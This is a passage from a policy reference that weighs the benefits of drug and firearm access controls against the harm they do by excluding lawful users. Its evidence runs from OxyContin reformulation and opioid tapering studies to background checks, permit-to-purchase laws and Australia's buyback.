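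*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) used a national survey to compare states by their rates of OxyContin misuse before Purdue reformulated the tablet in 2010. Misuse then fell most in the states where it had been highest, so the new tablet reduced misuse as Purdue had intended. But heroin deaths also rose fastest in those states, beginning soon after the change. Heroin deaths roughly tripled in the following years, and the paper's estimates imply that the reformulation could account for as much as 80 percent of the rise.

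In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) searched monthly data for the point at which each trend changed, without specifying a date in advance. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths grew more in areas where people had already had more access to both heroin and prescription opioids. They found no reduction in combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids, because a heroin death replaced each death that the reformulated tablet prevented.

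Measured in deaths, displacement (d in the equation at the start of this reference) was about one at first and probably higher later. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) followed the states for longer and found that those with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 also had larger later increases in deaths from illicit fentanyl and in overdose deaths overall. Heroin users had become customers of an illegal market, which later switched to fentanyl, a far more dangerous drug.

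Two other changes could each account for part of the increase that these studies attribute to the new tablet, so their exact figures are open to doubt. Heroin traffickers had been expanding across the country since about 2000, and may have done best where many people already misused opioids. The Florida operations against pill mills began at nearly the same time as the reformulation and removed another large source of tablets. But a gradual expansion of heroin trafficking does not easily explain the sharp change within weeks of August 2010, and the Florida crackdown would have harmed people in the same way as the reformulation, by cutting off the supply to those already dependent.

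None of the studies can fully count the people who never began to misuse OxyContin because the new version was unappealing. That benefit would build up slowly, while the harm to existing users came at once. Yet the later study, which had more time to detect any such benefit, found more deaths.

National figures fit this account. *Overdoses soared even as prescription pain pills plunged* (Rich and Ovalle, 2023) reports that pill shipments fell by nearly 45 percent between 2011 and 2019 while overdose deaths rose to record levels. The counties that received the most pills per person up to 2013 had the highest death rates from heroin and fentanyl over the next six years.

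### What misuse might have been without the regime

The Cato Institute disputes that the shipment data prove prescribing caused the opioid crisis, and cites survey research that found no such correlation. A map of pills and deaths cannot show whether one caused the other, since poor health and unemployment may increase both. Better evidence comes from a difference between states that predates OxyContin.

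In 1996 five states, including California, New York and Texas, required doctors to prescribe Schedule II drugs on special triplicate forms, with one copy going to the state. Doctors disliked the forms. Purdue's market research suggested that OxyContin would sell poorly in these states, so the company concentrated its marketing elsewhere. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans, Lieber and Powell, 2022) compares the five states with the rest of the country. In the years after OxyContin's launch, they received about half as much of the drug per person as the other states. Their overdose deaths grew more slowly for two decades, although most of them soon dropped the forms. The estimates imply that the other states would have had roughly a third fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had also used triplicate forms.

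Five states are a small group, and something else they had in common could have influenced the result. Before 1996, however, their overdose death rates were no lower than those of other states. The study is the strongest available defence of the regime, since it indicates that a modest extra burden on prescribers prevented a great deal of addiction. It also helps explain why the reformulation failed. The new tablet cut off people who were already dependent, whereas the forms had kept people from becoming dependent. The forms also had a drawback, because a doctor put off by paperwork may leave a patient in pain.

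Defenders of the regime can also point to barbiturates, a family of older sedatives that were a leading means of fatal poisoning in the mid-twentieth century. Some of the clearest evidence about restricting them comes from Australia. In *Rise and Fall of Suicide Rates in Australia*, Oliver and Hetzel (1972) found that suicides rose as subsidised sedatives became easier to get, then fell after the government limited the quantities in 1967. The United States moved the most abused barbiturates to Schedule II in the 1970s, and no large illegal industry grew up to replace them. The DEA quota for 2026 allows only 172 kilograms of secobarbital and 20 of amobarbital, both once common. The quota for pentobarbital is still 40,000 kilograms, mainly because vets use it to put animals down.

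Controls were probably only part of the reason doctors abandoned barbiturates. Benzodiazepines such as Valium, which had arrived in the early 1960s, were much less likely to kill someone who took too many, so doctors had a good reason to switch anyway, and patients lost little. People in severe pain, however, had no comparable substitute for opioids.

Methaqualone, or Quaalude, is a clearer success. The DEA persuaded foreign producers to stop supplying the powder, and Congress then moved the drug to Schedule I in 1984. The 2026 quota for the whole country is 60 grams.

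Amphetamine shows how much such a success can depend on medical opinion. Doctors had prescribed it freely for years for weight loss and low mood when officials put it in Schedule II in 1971 and cut production steeply. Doctors later began to prescribe stimulants widely for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and production quotas rose with demand. The DEA's initial quotas for 2026 were 26,450 kilograms of one form of amphetamine for sale and 51,291 kilograms of lisdexamfetamine, which the body converts into amphetamine.

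## Exclusion of patients and researchers

The rules that let billions of opioid pills through also keep medicines from patients who need them and drugs from scientists who want to study them. This loss is the exclusion cost, E in the equation at the start of this reference. To define it exactly, take each lawful user, subtract what that person got under the regime from what they would have had without it, and add up the differences:

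**E = Σ (V − A)**

V is the value of access without the regime, minus any harm the controlled good would have done to the user. A is the value of what the person actually got, such as a smaller dose, a later supply or a substitute. People with a good substitute lose little, unlike the cold sufferers left with phenylephrine. Time spent on forms belongs under C, not E.

Exclusion takes four forms:

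| Form | What happens to the lawful user | What official records usually show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Applies and is turned down | The number of refusals, but not what followed |
| Delay | Gets access late | Processing times, at best |
| Deterrence | Never applies | Nothing |
| Withdrawal | Loses access they already had | A fall in use, which can look like success |

Agencies seldom record the harm to patients and researchers who lose access, partly because the public holds them accountable for drugs diverted to illegal use but not for untreated pain. The harm is also hard to trace. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* describes a plan to study suicides among pain patients whose opioid doses had been cut, and it has to include ways of finding bereaved families because no central database of them exists.

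### Morphine in poor countries

Morphine is cheap, off patent and effective against severe pain. *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief* (Knaul, Farmer et al., 2017), written for a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, estimates how many people go without it.

An estimated 25.5 million of the 56.2 million people who died in 2015 had suffered seriously from ill health, as had another 35.5 million who survived the year. The estimates are based on disease statistics, not a survey of patients, and cover 20 health conditions, including cancer, HIV and dementia, and 15 symptoms that these conditions cause. Suffering counted as serious if only medical help could relieve it and it impaired a person's physical, social or emotional functioning. More than 80 percent of these 61 million people lived in low- and middle-income countries. Together they suffered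 for between 6 billion and 21 billion days that year, depending on how often different symptoms fell on the same days.

From 2010 to 2013, countries together received an average of 298.5 tonnes of medical opioids a year, measured as the equivalent amount of morphine. High-income countries received 287.7 tonnes of this and low-income countries 0.1 tonnes.

| Place | Milligrams a year per patient in need of palliative care | Share of estimated need met |
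|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| Haiti | 5.3 | 0.8% |
| India | 43 | 4% |
| Uganda | 53 | 11% |
| Mexico | 562 | 36% |
| Western Europe | 18,316 | 870% |
| United States | 55,704 | 3,150% |

*From Knaul and colleagues. Shares can exceed 100 percent because the supply also covers other uses, such as surgery.*

In the poorest tenth of countries, the opioid supply was 10 milligrams per patient, compared with an estimated need of about 2,170, according to Devpolicy (2018), a development policy blog. Filling the worldwide gap would take 48.5 tonnes a year, which would cost about $145 million at the lowest prices that some rich countries pay.

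Drug control explains part of this gap. Knaul and colleagues blame unduly restrictive laws and an exaggerated fear of addiction among doctors, regulators and families. They describe a feedback loop in which patients cannot get morphine, officials mistake low use for low need, and the country then makes or imports too little. In India, a 1985 narcotics law required hospitals to hold several licences to stock morphine, and medical use collapsed over the next decade. Uganda lets specially trained nurses prescribe morphine, and it supplied far more per patient than Nigeria, a richer country.

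The gap in opioid access also has causes unrelated to drug control. Many poor countries have too few clinics and staff, and *Towards opioid access without excess* adds that low profits and the risk of lawsuits discourage companies from making morphine. The whole gap is therefore an upper limit on the exclusion that drug control causes. Regulators have reason to fear diversion, but Western Europe distributes almost nine times its estimated palliative need without an overdose crisis on the American scale.

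### Cuts to opioid doses after 2016

Most patients in poor countries never had access to morphine, whereas many people in the United States had taken opioids for years before their doctors began to reduce the dose (tapering).

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued guidance on opioids for chronic pain. According to *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, the CDC questioned daily doses above the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine and advised against doses of 90 milligrams or more. If the risks outweighed the benefits, it recommended that doctors taper doses by no more than about 10 percent a week. The guidance was voluntary, but some states and insurers turned parts of it into fixed limits.

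Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 patients who had taken at least 50 milligrams of opioids a day for a year, and counted any dose cut of 15 percent or more as a taper. Psychiatric News Alert's *Opioid Tapering Associated With Increased Risks of Overdose, Mental Health Crises* (2021) reports that for every 100 patients followed for a year, there were 9.3 overdose events after a taper and 5.5 without one. There were 7.6 mental health crises, such as suicide attempts and emergency treatment for depression, after a taper and 3.3 without one. The overdose figures also include hospital visits for alcohol intoxication and drug withdrawal, according to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021).

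This comparison may exaggerate the harm because of confounding. Doctors often reduce a dose because the patient is already in trouble, and that trouble can also cause the emergency. The tapered patients had higher rates of drug use disorders, depression, anxiety and previous overdoses. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but insurance claims don't record why a doctor cut the dose.

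Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, addressed part of this problem by comparing 19,377 of the tapered patients before and after their tapers began. In the second year after a taper began, overdose or withdrawal events were 57 percent more frequent than before it, and mental health crises were 52 percent more frequent. The researchers had expected the risks to fall in the long run.

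Overdoses nearly doubled among patients whose dose had returned to about its old level, but did not rise among those who had stopped opioids completely. Losing the drug does not by itself explain this pattern. Unstable dosing might be the cause, or some patients' health may have been getting worse, which a comparison of the same people over time cannot rule out.

*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) excluded patients with signs of opioid misuse. Among the remaining 199,836, about 1.10 percent of those who tapered had an overdose, a suicide attempt or recorded suicidal thoughts within roughly ten months, compared with 0.96 percent of those on a stable dose, a difference of about one event per 670 patients. The difference was larger at doses of 200 milligrams or more, with no clear increase below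 90 milligrams.

Two other studies found no harm from tapering, and one of them found a benefit. In British Columbia, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* found no link between tapering and overdose among people without opioid use disorder, though about 70 percent of its patients started below 50 milligrams. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, studied people who had recently become long-term opioid users in a Californian health system with a programme to support tapering. Those who tapered early had about half the overdose risk of those who did not, although the estimate is based on only 75 patients who overdosed.

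Together, the studies suggest that cutting a high, long-established dose does some harm, though probably much less than the raw comparison implies, and that acting early with support may be safe. None of them looks separately at patients whose doses were cut because of the guidance. Larochelle and colleagues found no larger effect in 2016–2018 than in earlier years.

The CDC nevertheless concluded that misuse of its opioid guidance had hurt people. Its revised guidance, *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022), reported that rigid dose limits, rapid tapers and the abandonment of patients had contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal symptoms, overdoses and suicidal behaviour. Some insurers and clinics had applied the limits to cancer patients, whom the earlier guidance excluded. The revision removed most specific doses from the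 headline recommendations to make them harder to turn into rules.

Refusing opioids to patients who have never taken them may do less harm. Dowell and colleagues found little evidence that the drugs help chronic pain for longer than a year, so V may be small or negative for some of these patients.

### Research on Schedule I drugs

A US laboratory that wants to study a Schedule I drug such as psilocybin must register with the DEA and submit its research protocol, which the health department reviews. It also needs secure storage and any licence its state requires, and a DEA investigator may inspect the site. A trial in humans also requires FDA authorisation and approval from an ethics board.

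The laboratory then has to find a lawful supplier. For more than 50 years, researchers could use only cannabis grown at the University of Mississippi, as *Neurogenetic and Epigenetic Aspects of Cannabinoids* describes. The DEA began to end that monopoly in 2021.

A registered laboratory that wants to add a second Schedule I drug must resubmit the same documents. *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs*, a guide for researchers, advises against applying for several drugs at once, because the DEA's system cannot approve the applications separately. The guide tells researchers to expect the same wait for an added drug as for a new application, though some report a faster answer. Evidence on waiting times is mostly anecdotal.

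Costs can also end research already under way. In *Illegal Drugs Laws*, the British pharmacologist David Nutt describes a project to develop relatives of MDMA (ecstasy) to treat involuntary movements in Parkinson's disease. Shops started selling similar compounds as recreational drugs, and the government banned a broad family that included the ones under study. The project stopped because some of its sites could not afford the licences they then needed. Nutt is a prominent critic of drug laws, but the case is a clear example of existing users losing access.

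Congress removed some of these obstacles in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act:

- A researcher already registered for Schedule I or II drugs can notify the DEA and start work after 30 days.
- For a researcher without a registration, the DEA must grant one within 45 days or begin formal proceedings to refuse it.
- Colleagues at one institution can share a registration, as can sites in the same city or county. Previously each site needed its own, according to Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm.
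- Adding a drug from the same or a less strict schedule no longer requires a new inspection.
- Researchers already registered for a Schedule I drug can continue studying a substance that the government adds to the schedule, if they apply within 90 days.

The 30- and 45-day routes are open only to studies that the FDA has authorised or that the health, defence or veterans' department runs or funds. In February 2026, the non-profit BrainFutures (2026) was still preparing to urge the DEA to issue the regulations and guidance that researchers needed to benefit from the reforms.

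The Act also put a family of fentanyl-related substances permanently in Schedule I. Like China's 2019 listing of the fentanyl family, this controls new variants, but it also covers compounds that nobody has tested as medicines. UCLA's *The HALT Fentanyl Act and Impact on Research* warns that researchers cannot keep even old samples without a registration. Whether the law excludes fewer scientists overall depends on how many use the faster routes and how many abandon work on the newly listed family.

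Besides the DEA's controls, cannabis researchers face barriers from the FDA, ethics boards, state rules and a limited supply of research-grade products. *Bridging the Regulatory Chasm in Investigator‐Initiated Human Subject Cannabis Research* argues that moving cannabis to Schedule III would not, by itself, remove these barriers.

### Quotas, shortages and late refills

In October 2022 the FDA announced a shortage of Adderall, an amphetamine medicine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Many patients blamed the DEA's production quotas. The two agencies replied in an August 2023 letter that manufacturers had sold only about 70 percent of their amphetamine quota in 2022 and could have made roughly 1 billion more doses.

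Demand for stimulants also rose by almost 50 percent between 2012 and 2021, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Balancing access to ADHD medication* (2023) links a 10 percent jump in prescriptions in 2020–2021 to an emergency policy that let doctors prescribe controlled drugs online without first seeing the patient in person.

The unused 30 percent is strong evidence that the national quota was not too low, but a quota can still limit an individual firm. Suppose one company makes only 30 units of its 60-unit quota, while another makes all 40 units of its quota and could make 70. The industry has used 70 percent of its total quota, but the second company's limit keeps it from making up the first company's shortfall. In 2023 the agencies asked firms that did not want to produce more to give up their remaining quota so that others could use it. By November,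 17 of 18 manufacturers had said they would use their full quotas, and the DEA (2023) was changing how it allocated them. Quotas probably did not start the shortage, but they may have prolonged it. Monthly records for each firm could settle the question by showing whether any had spare capacity but no quota left.

Patients also need a new prescription every time they fill a Schedule II stimulant, so someone whose pharmacy has run out may have to go back to the doctor before trying another pharmacy. In *Everything's a Challenge*, Johnson, Stjepanovic and colleagues (2024) interviewed people with ADHD, who said that controls against misuse made the shortage harder to cope with.

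Even a short delay in getting medication can be dangerous for people with epilepsy. *When regulation disrupts treatment* (Sepulveda, Shegog and colleagues, 2026) analyses interviews with 53 adults with epilepsy in Arizona and Texas. One had asked for a refill two weeks early, but the pharmacy could not process it yet because the drug was a controlled substance. By the time it could, the drug was out of stock. The patient ran out and had two or three seizures.

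Sepulveda and colleagues also cite a survey of 236 US neurology clinicians, of whom 96 percent had seen at least one patient have seizures after missing doses of a controlled epilepsy drug. The share of patients affected could be far smaller. Insurance rules and low pharmacy stocks also caused some of the delays in getting these drugs.

### Who bears the loss

Access controls often do most harm to the people who are hardest for a gatekeeper to check or least able to keep trying, who are not necessarily the most dangerous. For example, a university team with a federal grant qualifies for the 30-day route to Schedule I research, but a small company with neither government funding nor FDA authorisation does not, even if its work is just as safe.

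Distance has a similar effect. One of the epilepsy patients lived more than an hour from the pharmacy and could not drive because of the condition. After finding a lift, the patient learned that the pharmacy could not release the medicine for another three days. A patient living next to the pharmacy would have lost a few minutes under the same rule.

Gatekeepers' judgements can add to the inequality. Dowell and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who saw evidence of misuse were substantially more likely to stop prescribing opioids to Black patients than to white patients. The people who lose most from restrictions may also be the least able to complain. Knaul and colleagues note that many patients who need palliative care are too weak to campaign, or die before they can.

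### Whether the exclusion is worth its price

Defenders of these regimes can reply that the regimes deliberately accept some exclusion for the sake of safety. Gatekeepers cannot know everyone's intentions, so any rule strict enough to stop misusers will also stop some lawful users. The number of Americans who reported misusing prescription opioids fell from 12.5 million in 2015 to 9.7 million in 2019, while doctors were prescribing fewer of them. Other changes may have contributed, but if tighter prescribing caused even part of the decline, the benefit could outweigh considerable inconvenience.

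The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it does not establish how much exclusion is worth accepting. Suppose a gatekeeper refuses a group of applicants, of whom a share p would have misused the good. Each misuser would have done harm h, each lawful applicant loses L, and d is displacement, as before. Leaving compliance costs aside, refusal is worthwhile if

**p × h × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × L**

As an invented example, if h is $50,000, d is 50 percent and L is $500, refusal does more good than harm when more than about 2 percent of the group are misusers. If L, the loss to each lawful applicant, is instead $5,000, the share must exceed about 17 percent. A rule that is reasonable for a cold remedy can therefore be much too strict for an epilepsy drug, even if both attract the same proportion of misusers.

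Regulators could investigate a random sample of refusals to learn how many applicants had lawful purposes, and survey eligible people who never applied. They could also publish the longest waits as well as the average. To measure the harm of withdrawal, researchers could link prescription records to death records and compare patients just above a dose limit with those just below it, who should otherwise be similar.

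The HALT Fentanyl Act ordered one study of fentanyl research, which the Justice Department's inspector general must complete within a year. The study covers only the kinds of research that qualify for the faster routes, and it would omit any laboratory that gave up before applying.

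## Firearms and the screening of buyers

US law requires gun makers and dealers to be licensed, but unlike the rules on addictive medicines, it relies mainly on checking the final buyer. Before each sale, a dealer must find out whether the customer belongs to a group that Congress has barred from having guns. Some states screen buyers much more thoroughly than federal law requires, which has let researchers compare lighter and stricter screening.

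### The check at the counter

Federal law bars people convicted of felonies or domestic violence misdemeanours and people under certain restraining orders from buying firearms, as *Importance of categories of crime for predicting future violent crime* explains. Other barred groups include users of illegal drugs, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and immigrants in the country unlawfully.

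The buyer shows identification and fills in a federal form, on which a false answer is a crime. The dealer then contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System, or a state agency in states that run their own checks. According to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, the result normally comes within minutes. If there is no result after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale.

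The three-day rule prevents the FBI from blocking a sale by never replying, but it also lets a barred buyer get a gun if the FBI doesn't find the disqualifying record in time. In 2019 about 261,000 of the FBI's checks ran past the deadline, and the FBI asked federal agents to recover guns from nearly 3,000 buyers who turned out to be barred. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015 had bought his pistol after the three days ran out, because the FBI had not found the record that would have stopped the sale. Since 2022 the FBI has had up to ten business days to check buyers under 21 if a first search suggests a disqualifying juvenile record.

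Private sales are a larger gap, because federal law doesn't require a background check when an unlicensed person sells a gun. *A synthetic control study of the effects of comprehensive background check policies* (Charbonneau, McCort and colleagues, 2026) cites survey estimates that 28 to 43 percent of guns come from someone other than a licensed dealer. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia require checks for most private handgun sales.

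Few buyers fail the background check. In 2019 the FBI turned down 103,592 of the 8.2 million buyers it checked itself, or about 1.3 percent. Many riskier buyers pass. In California, 17 percent of legal buyers have a criminal record that does not disqualify them, and research has linked convictions for violent misdemeanours to seven times the usual risk of a later arrest.

### Permits, registers and licences

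Under a permit-to-purchase law, a public office rather than the shop decides who may buy a gun. The buyer applies to the police or a state agency, usually in person and often with fingerprints, and later shows the permit to the seller. A private seller can ask to see a permit as easily as a dealer can. Connecticut's 1995 law also required eight hours of safety training and raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21.

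The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires machine guns to be registered. A buyer sends the federal government an application with fingerprints and a photograph, pays a $200 tax and waits for approval before taking the gun home. The tax was equivalent to more than $4,500 today when it was introduced, and Congress has never raised it. In 1986 Congress closed the register to new machine guns for private owners, leaving roughly 176,000 that they could still trade. Prices rose to tens of thousands of dollars as a result.

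Police know of only a handful of killings with lawfully registered machine guns. It is hard to say how much of this is due to vetting, because the guns cost as much as a car and are registered in the buyer's name, so few criminals would buy one anyway. The register also did not stop illegal supply. From 2012 to 2016, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) counted 814 recovered conversion devices, which make an ordinary gun fire automatically. Over the next five years it counted 5,454.

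Australia combined licensing, registration and a ban. On 28 April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people and injured 23 at Port Arthur, Tasmania (Predavec, Grundy and Campbell, *Australian gun control*, 2025). Within two weeks the federal and state governments had settled on the National Firearms Agreement. It barred most people from owning semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Every owner needed a licence and a genuine reason for having a gun, such as farming or sport, but self-defence did not qualify. Owners also had to wait 28 days for permission to buy a gun and register each one they owned.

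The government then bought back about 650,000 newly banned guns. This cut the national stock by around one-fifth and nearly halved the number of households with a gun, according to research by Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill that the fact-checking site Snopes quotes. The American check does not remove guns that people already own.

### The Brady Act and the five-day wait

The Brady Act began requiring background checks nationwide in February 1994. It also made handgun buyers wait up to five days until the instant background check system opened in 1998. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia already had equivalent rules, so little changed there. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared these jurisdictions with the 32 states that had to tighten their rules, using the four years before and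 after the law.

Ludwig and Cook found no effect on homicide. The adult gun homicide rate fell by 0.12 per 100,000 more in the 32 states than in the others, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.12 to a rise of 0.88. Adult gun deaths had followed similar trends in both groups of states before the law. Trends in killings of people under 21 had already diverged, so they left those killings out of the main comparison.

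Gun suicides among people aged 55 or over fell by 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6 percent, while suicides by other means rose by 0.38 per 100,000. If the rise came from people switching methods because of the law, it offset about 40 percent of the fall in gun suicides, but it could also be chance. The fall in suicides by all methods was too small to distinguish from zero.

The waiting period seems to have mattered more than the background check. Gun suicides among older people fell by 1.03 per 100,000 in the 27 states that gained both, but by a statistically insignificant 0.17 in the five that gained only the check. Five states are too few to be conclusive, but the result makes sense. Most people in a suicidal crisis have no disqualifying record and would pass a check, but their crisis may end before the waiting period does.

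Ludwig and Cook's comparison of two groups of states could have understated the Brady Act's benefit. Traffickers had been buying guns in states with lax rules and selling them in strict ones. If the act disrupted that trade, homicides may have fallen in both groups, and the difference between them would not reflect the full decline.

### Universal checks

In 1991 California began requiring a check for private gun sales too, and at the same time barred people convicted of violent misdemeanours from buying guns. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 17 studies, including one in which Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues compared California with a synthetic control over the following decade. That study found no net change in gun homicides. Gun suicides fell, but suicides by other means fell by about as much, which points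 to some other cause. Indiana and Tennessee repealed similar laws in 1998, and gun deaths did not change there either.

Those early laws depended on patchy records, so later ones might have worked better. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* examined four states that adopted universal checks between 2013 and 2015, and again found no change in gun homicides. Charbonneau and colleagues then studied gun robberies and assaults, which are much more common than killings, in five states. On average, the rate of gun robberies was 0.5 per 100,000 higher than in the synthetic control, and the rate of gun assaults was 0.4 per 100,000 higher.

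These results do not prove that the laws had no effect. The plausible effect on gun robberies ranges from 9.7 fewer per 100,000 to 8.4 more. Since the average rate was around 30, the laws could have cut gun robberies by almost a third without the study detecting it.

Studies of individual buyers are more encouraging. The researcher Rose Kagawa told The Trace (2019), a news site that covers guns, that people refused a gun after a check have lower arrest rates afterwards than comparable people who get one, but the effect does not appear in figures for whole states. A rough calculation suggests that universal check laws stop too few sales for it to show. Suppose that without such a law 35 of every 100 guns change hands unchecked. In a 2019 survey, 22 percent of owners in states that required checks for all sales had still got their latest gun without one. On those figures, the law adds checks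 to 13 of every 100 sales. If 1.3 percent of those checks lead to a refusal, the law stops about 17 of every 10,000 sales.

The true number could be higher, because people with criminal records have a reason to prefer private sellers and some will give up without trying. It could also be lower, because anyone who fails the check can steal a gun or send a "straw purchaser", someone with a clean record who buys on another person's behalf, much as organisers recruited people to buy cold medicine. After the new laws took effect, the number of checks rose in Delaware and Oregon but not measurably in Colorado or Washington, which suggests that many private sellers there ignored the requirement or did not know about it.

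### Permit laws in Connecticut and Missouri

Connecticut introduced a handgun permit in 1995, and Missouri abolished one in 2007 that had been in place since the 1920s. In *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (2020), McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues found that firearm deaths fell in Connecticut and rose in Missouri after these changes, as would be expected if permits reduce deaths. They found no consistent effect in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks at the point of sale.

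| Change in the law | Period studied | Gun homicides | Gun suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts a permit, 1995 | 1984–2005 | −40% | Not studied |
| Connecticut adopts a permit, 1995 | 1985–2017 | −28% | −23% to −41% |
| Missouri repeals its permit, 2007 | 1985–2017 | +47% | +24% |
| Permit for every kind of gun, 48 states | 1976–2022 | −18% | Not studied |
| Universal checks without such a permit, 48 states | 1976–2022 | +4%, not significant | Not studied |

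*Estimates from the review by Degli Esposti and colleagues (first row), McCourt and colleagues (second and third) and Siegel (last two).*

The first estimate for Connecticut drew immediate criticism. VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, pointed out that the synthetic Connecticut was mostly Rhode Island, which had a strange spike in crime after 1995. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that gun homicides in the real Connecticut had roughly followed the national trend before and after the law, so what needed explaining was the rise in Rhode Island. The objection has some force, since the estimated fall shrank from 40 to 28 percent when McCourt and colleagues followed Connecticut for another 12 years.

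In Missouri, killings without guns also rose, by 18 percent relative to the synthetic control. The repeal of a gun permit should not have caused that, so something else was evidently making the state more violent. The 2007 act that ended the permit also widened the right to use deadly force against intruders, and the protests and unrest in Ferguson, near St Louis, preceded a surge of killings in the area from 2014. Still, gun homicides rose much more than other homicides.

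Police records of where guns came from give some independent support. Li, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Examining a Hypothesized Causal Chain for the Effects of the 2007 Repeal*, reasoned that if the repeal had caused more killings, more of the guns used in them should have been sold in Missouri within the year before the crime. Earlier federal tracing data had shown that, among all guns Missouri police recovered, the share first sold in the state rose from 56 percent in 2006 to 72 percent in 2012. A general rise in violence would not obviously change where the guns came from.

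Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, compared both kinds of law in one model and found that only permits were associated with fewer gun homicides. Permits had no significant association with homicides by other means, as one would expect if they work by restricting access to guns. The study counts only permits that cover every kind of gun, so the result does not come from Missouri's handgun permit law. But only seven states adopted such a law during the period, and the plausible effect ranges from a 2 percent to a 32 percent fall in gun homicides. In about half of those states, gun homicides had already been following a somewhat different trend from the rest of the country.

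Results from other states are less consistent. *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers people aged 15 to 24. Deaths changed as expected in Connecticut and Missouri, but results were mixed in Maryland, which adopted a permit, and Michigan, which dropped one.

#### Why a permit might do more than a check

Siegel suggests two reasons. Applicants usually have to appear at a law enforcement agency, which searches state records. These show restraining orders and violent misdemeanours more reliably than the federal database does. Facing a police officer probably also deters straw purchasers, who risk little by lying to a shop assistant. No rule lets the sale proceed by default after three days, so a buyer whose check is unfinished usually cannot get a gun.

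A permit also takes time to get, and some of its effect may come from the wait. That would fit the large estimates for suicide, which better criminal records cannot easily explain. Connecticut's permit law also raised the minimum age and required training, so the state's figures reflect the combined effect of these changes. Some people may decide that a gun is not worth the trouble, as doctors did with triplicate prescription forms. In that case the permit reduces deaths partly by reducing lawful ownership, and the number of refusals understates how many lawful buyers it excludes.

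The main rival explanation is that states choose their own laws, and those that adopt permits tend to have other strict gun laws and may already be getting safer. The research also comes from a small circle of academics, one of whom co-wrote seven of the 17 studies in the review by Degli Esposti and colleagues. The reviewers nevertheless call the evidence for permits compelling and the results for other gun policies varied.

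### RAND's grades for the research

The research organisation RAND (2026) has made the most thorough attempt to grade this literature, spending ten years reviewing studies of 18 kinds of US gun policy. The fifth and last scheduled edition of its review draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND is now more confident that permits may reduce homicides.

Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises the grades, which run from inconclusive through limited and moderate to supportive:

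| Policy | Outcome | Evidence of a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by licensed dealers | Gun homicides | Moderate |
| Checks on private sales | All homicides | Moderate |
| Permit to purchase | Gun homicides and all homicides | Limited |
| Waiting periods | Gun suicides and all homicides | Moderate |
| Safe storage laws | Gun suicides, accidents and gun homicides among the young | Supportive |

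*RAND's grades as Napoletano reports them.*

A grade describes how many sound studies point the same way, so a policy with a large effect in two or three states can score lower than one with a small effect in many. The grades can therefore appear to reverse the findings on permits and universal checks, since permits have had few natural experiments. The moderate grade for private-sale checks is harder to reconcile with the repeated null results from single states. Charbonneau and colleagues cite four multi-state studies that linked universal checks to fewer homicides. Such studies may have counted permit states among those with universal checks, which would attribute the effect of permits to the checks. RAND's review also stopped at the end of 2024, before Charbonneau and colleagues published.

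Readers have tended to cite the grades that support their own views. NRA-ILA (2018), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, used the first edition to argue for dealer checks and better mental health records, and against most of what gun-control groups wanted. Some states have since tightened the screening of buyers. In 2025 Washington passed a permit law that takes effect in May 2027, and Colorado passed a law that has required training and an eligibility card for many semi-automatic guns since August 2026.

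### The dispute over Australia

Australia's reform was much larger than any of these American laws, but it is harder to evaluate because it covered the whole country. Gun deaths fell after 1996, but they were already falling before then, and researchers have disagreed for twenty years about whether the decline sped up.

Lee and Suardi (2008), in *Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, looked for a sudden break in the trend in gun deaths and found little evidence of one. Their method is best at detecting abrupt changes, so it could have missed a gradual effect of the buyback, which took about a year. Leigh and Neill compared Australian states instead. They found that gun suicides fell most where the government had bought back the most guns per person, and they estimated an overall reduction in gun suicides of almost 80 percent. Their estimate for gun homicides was similar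 but much less certain.

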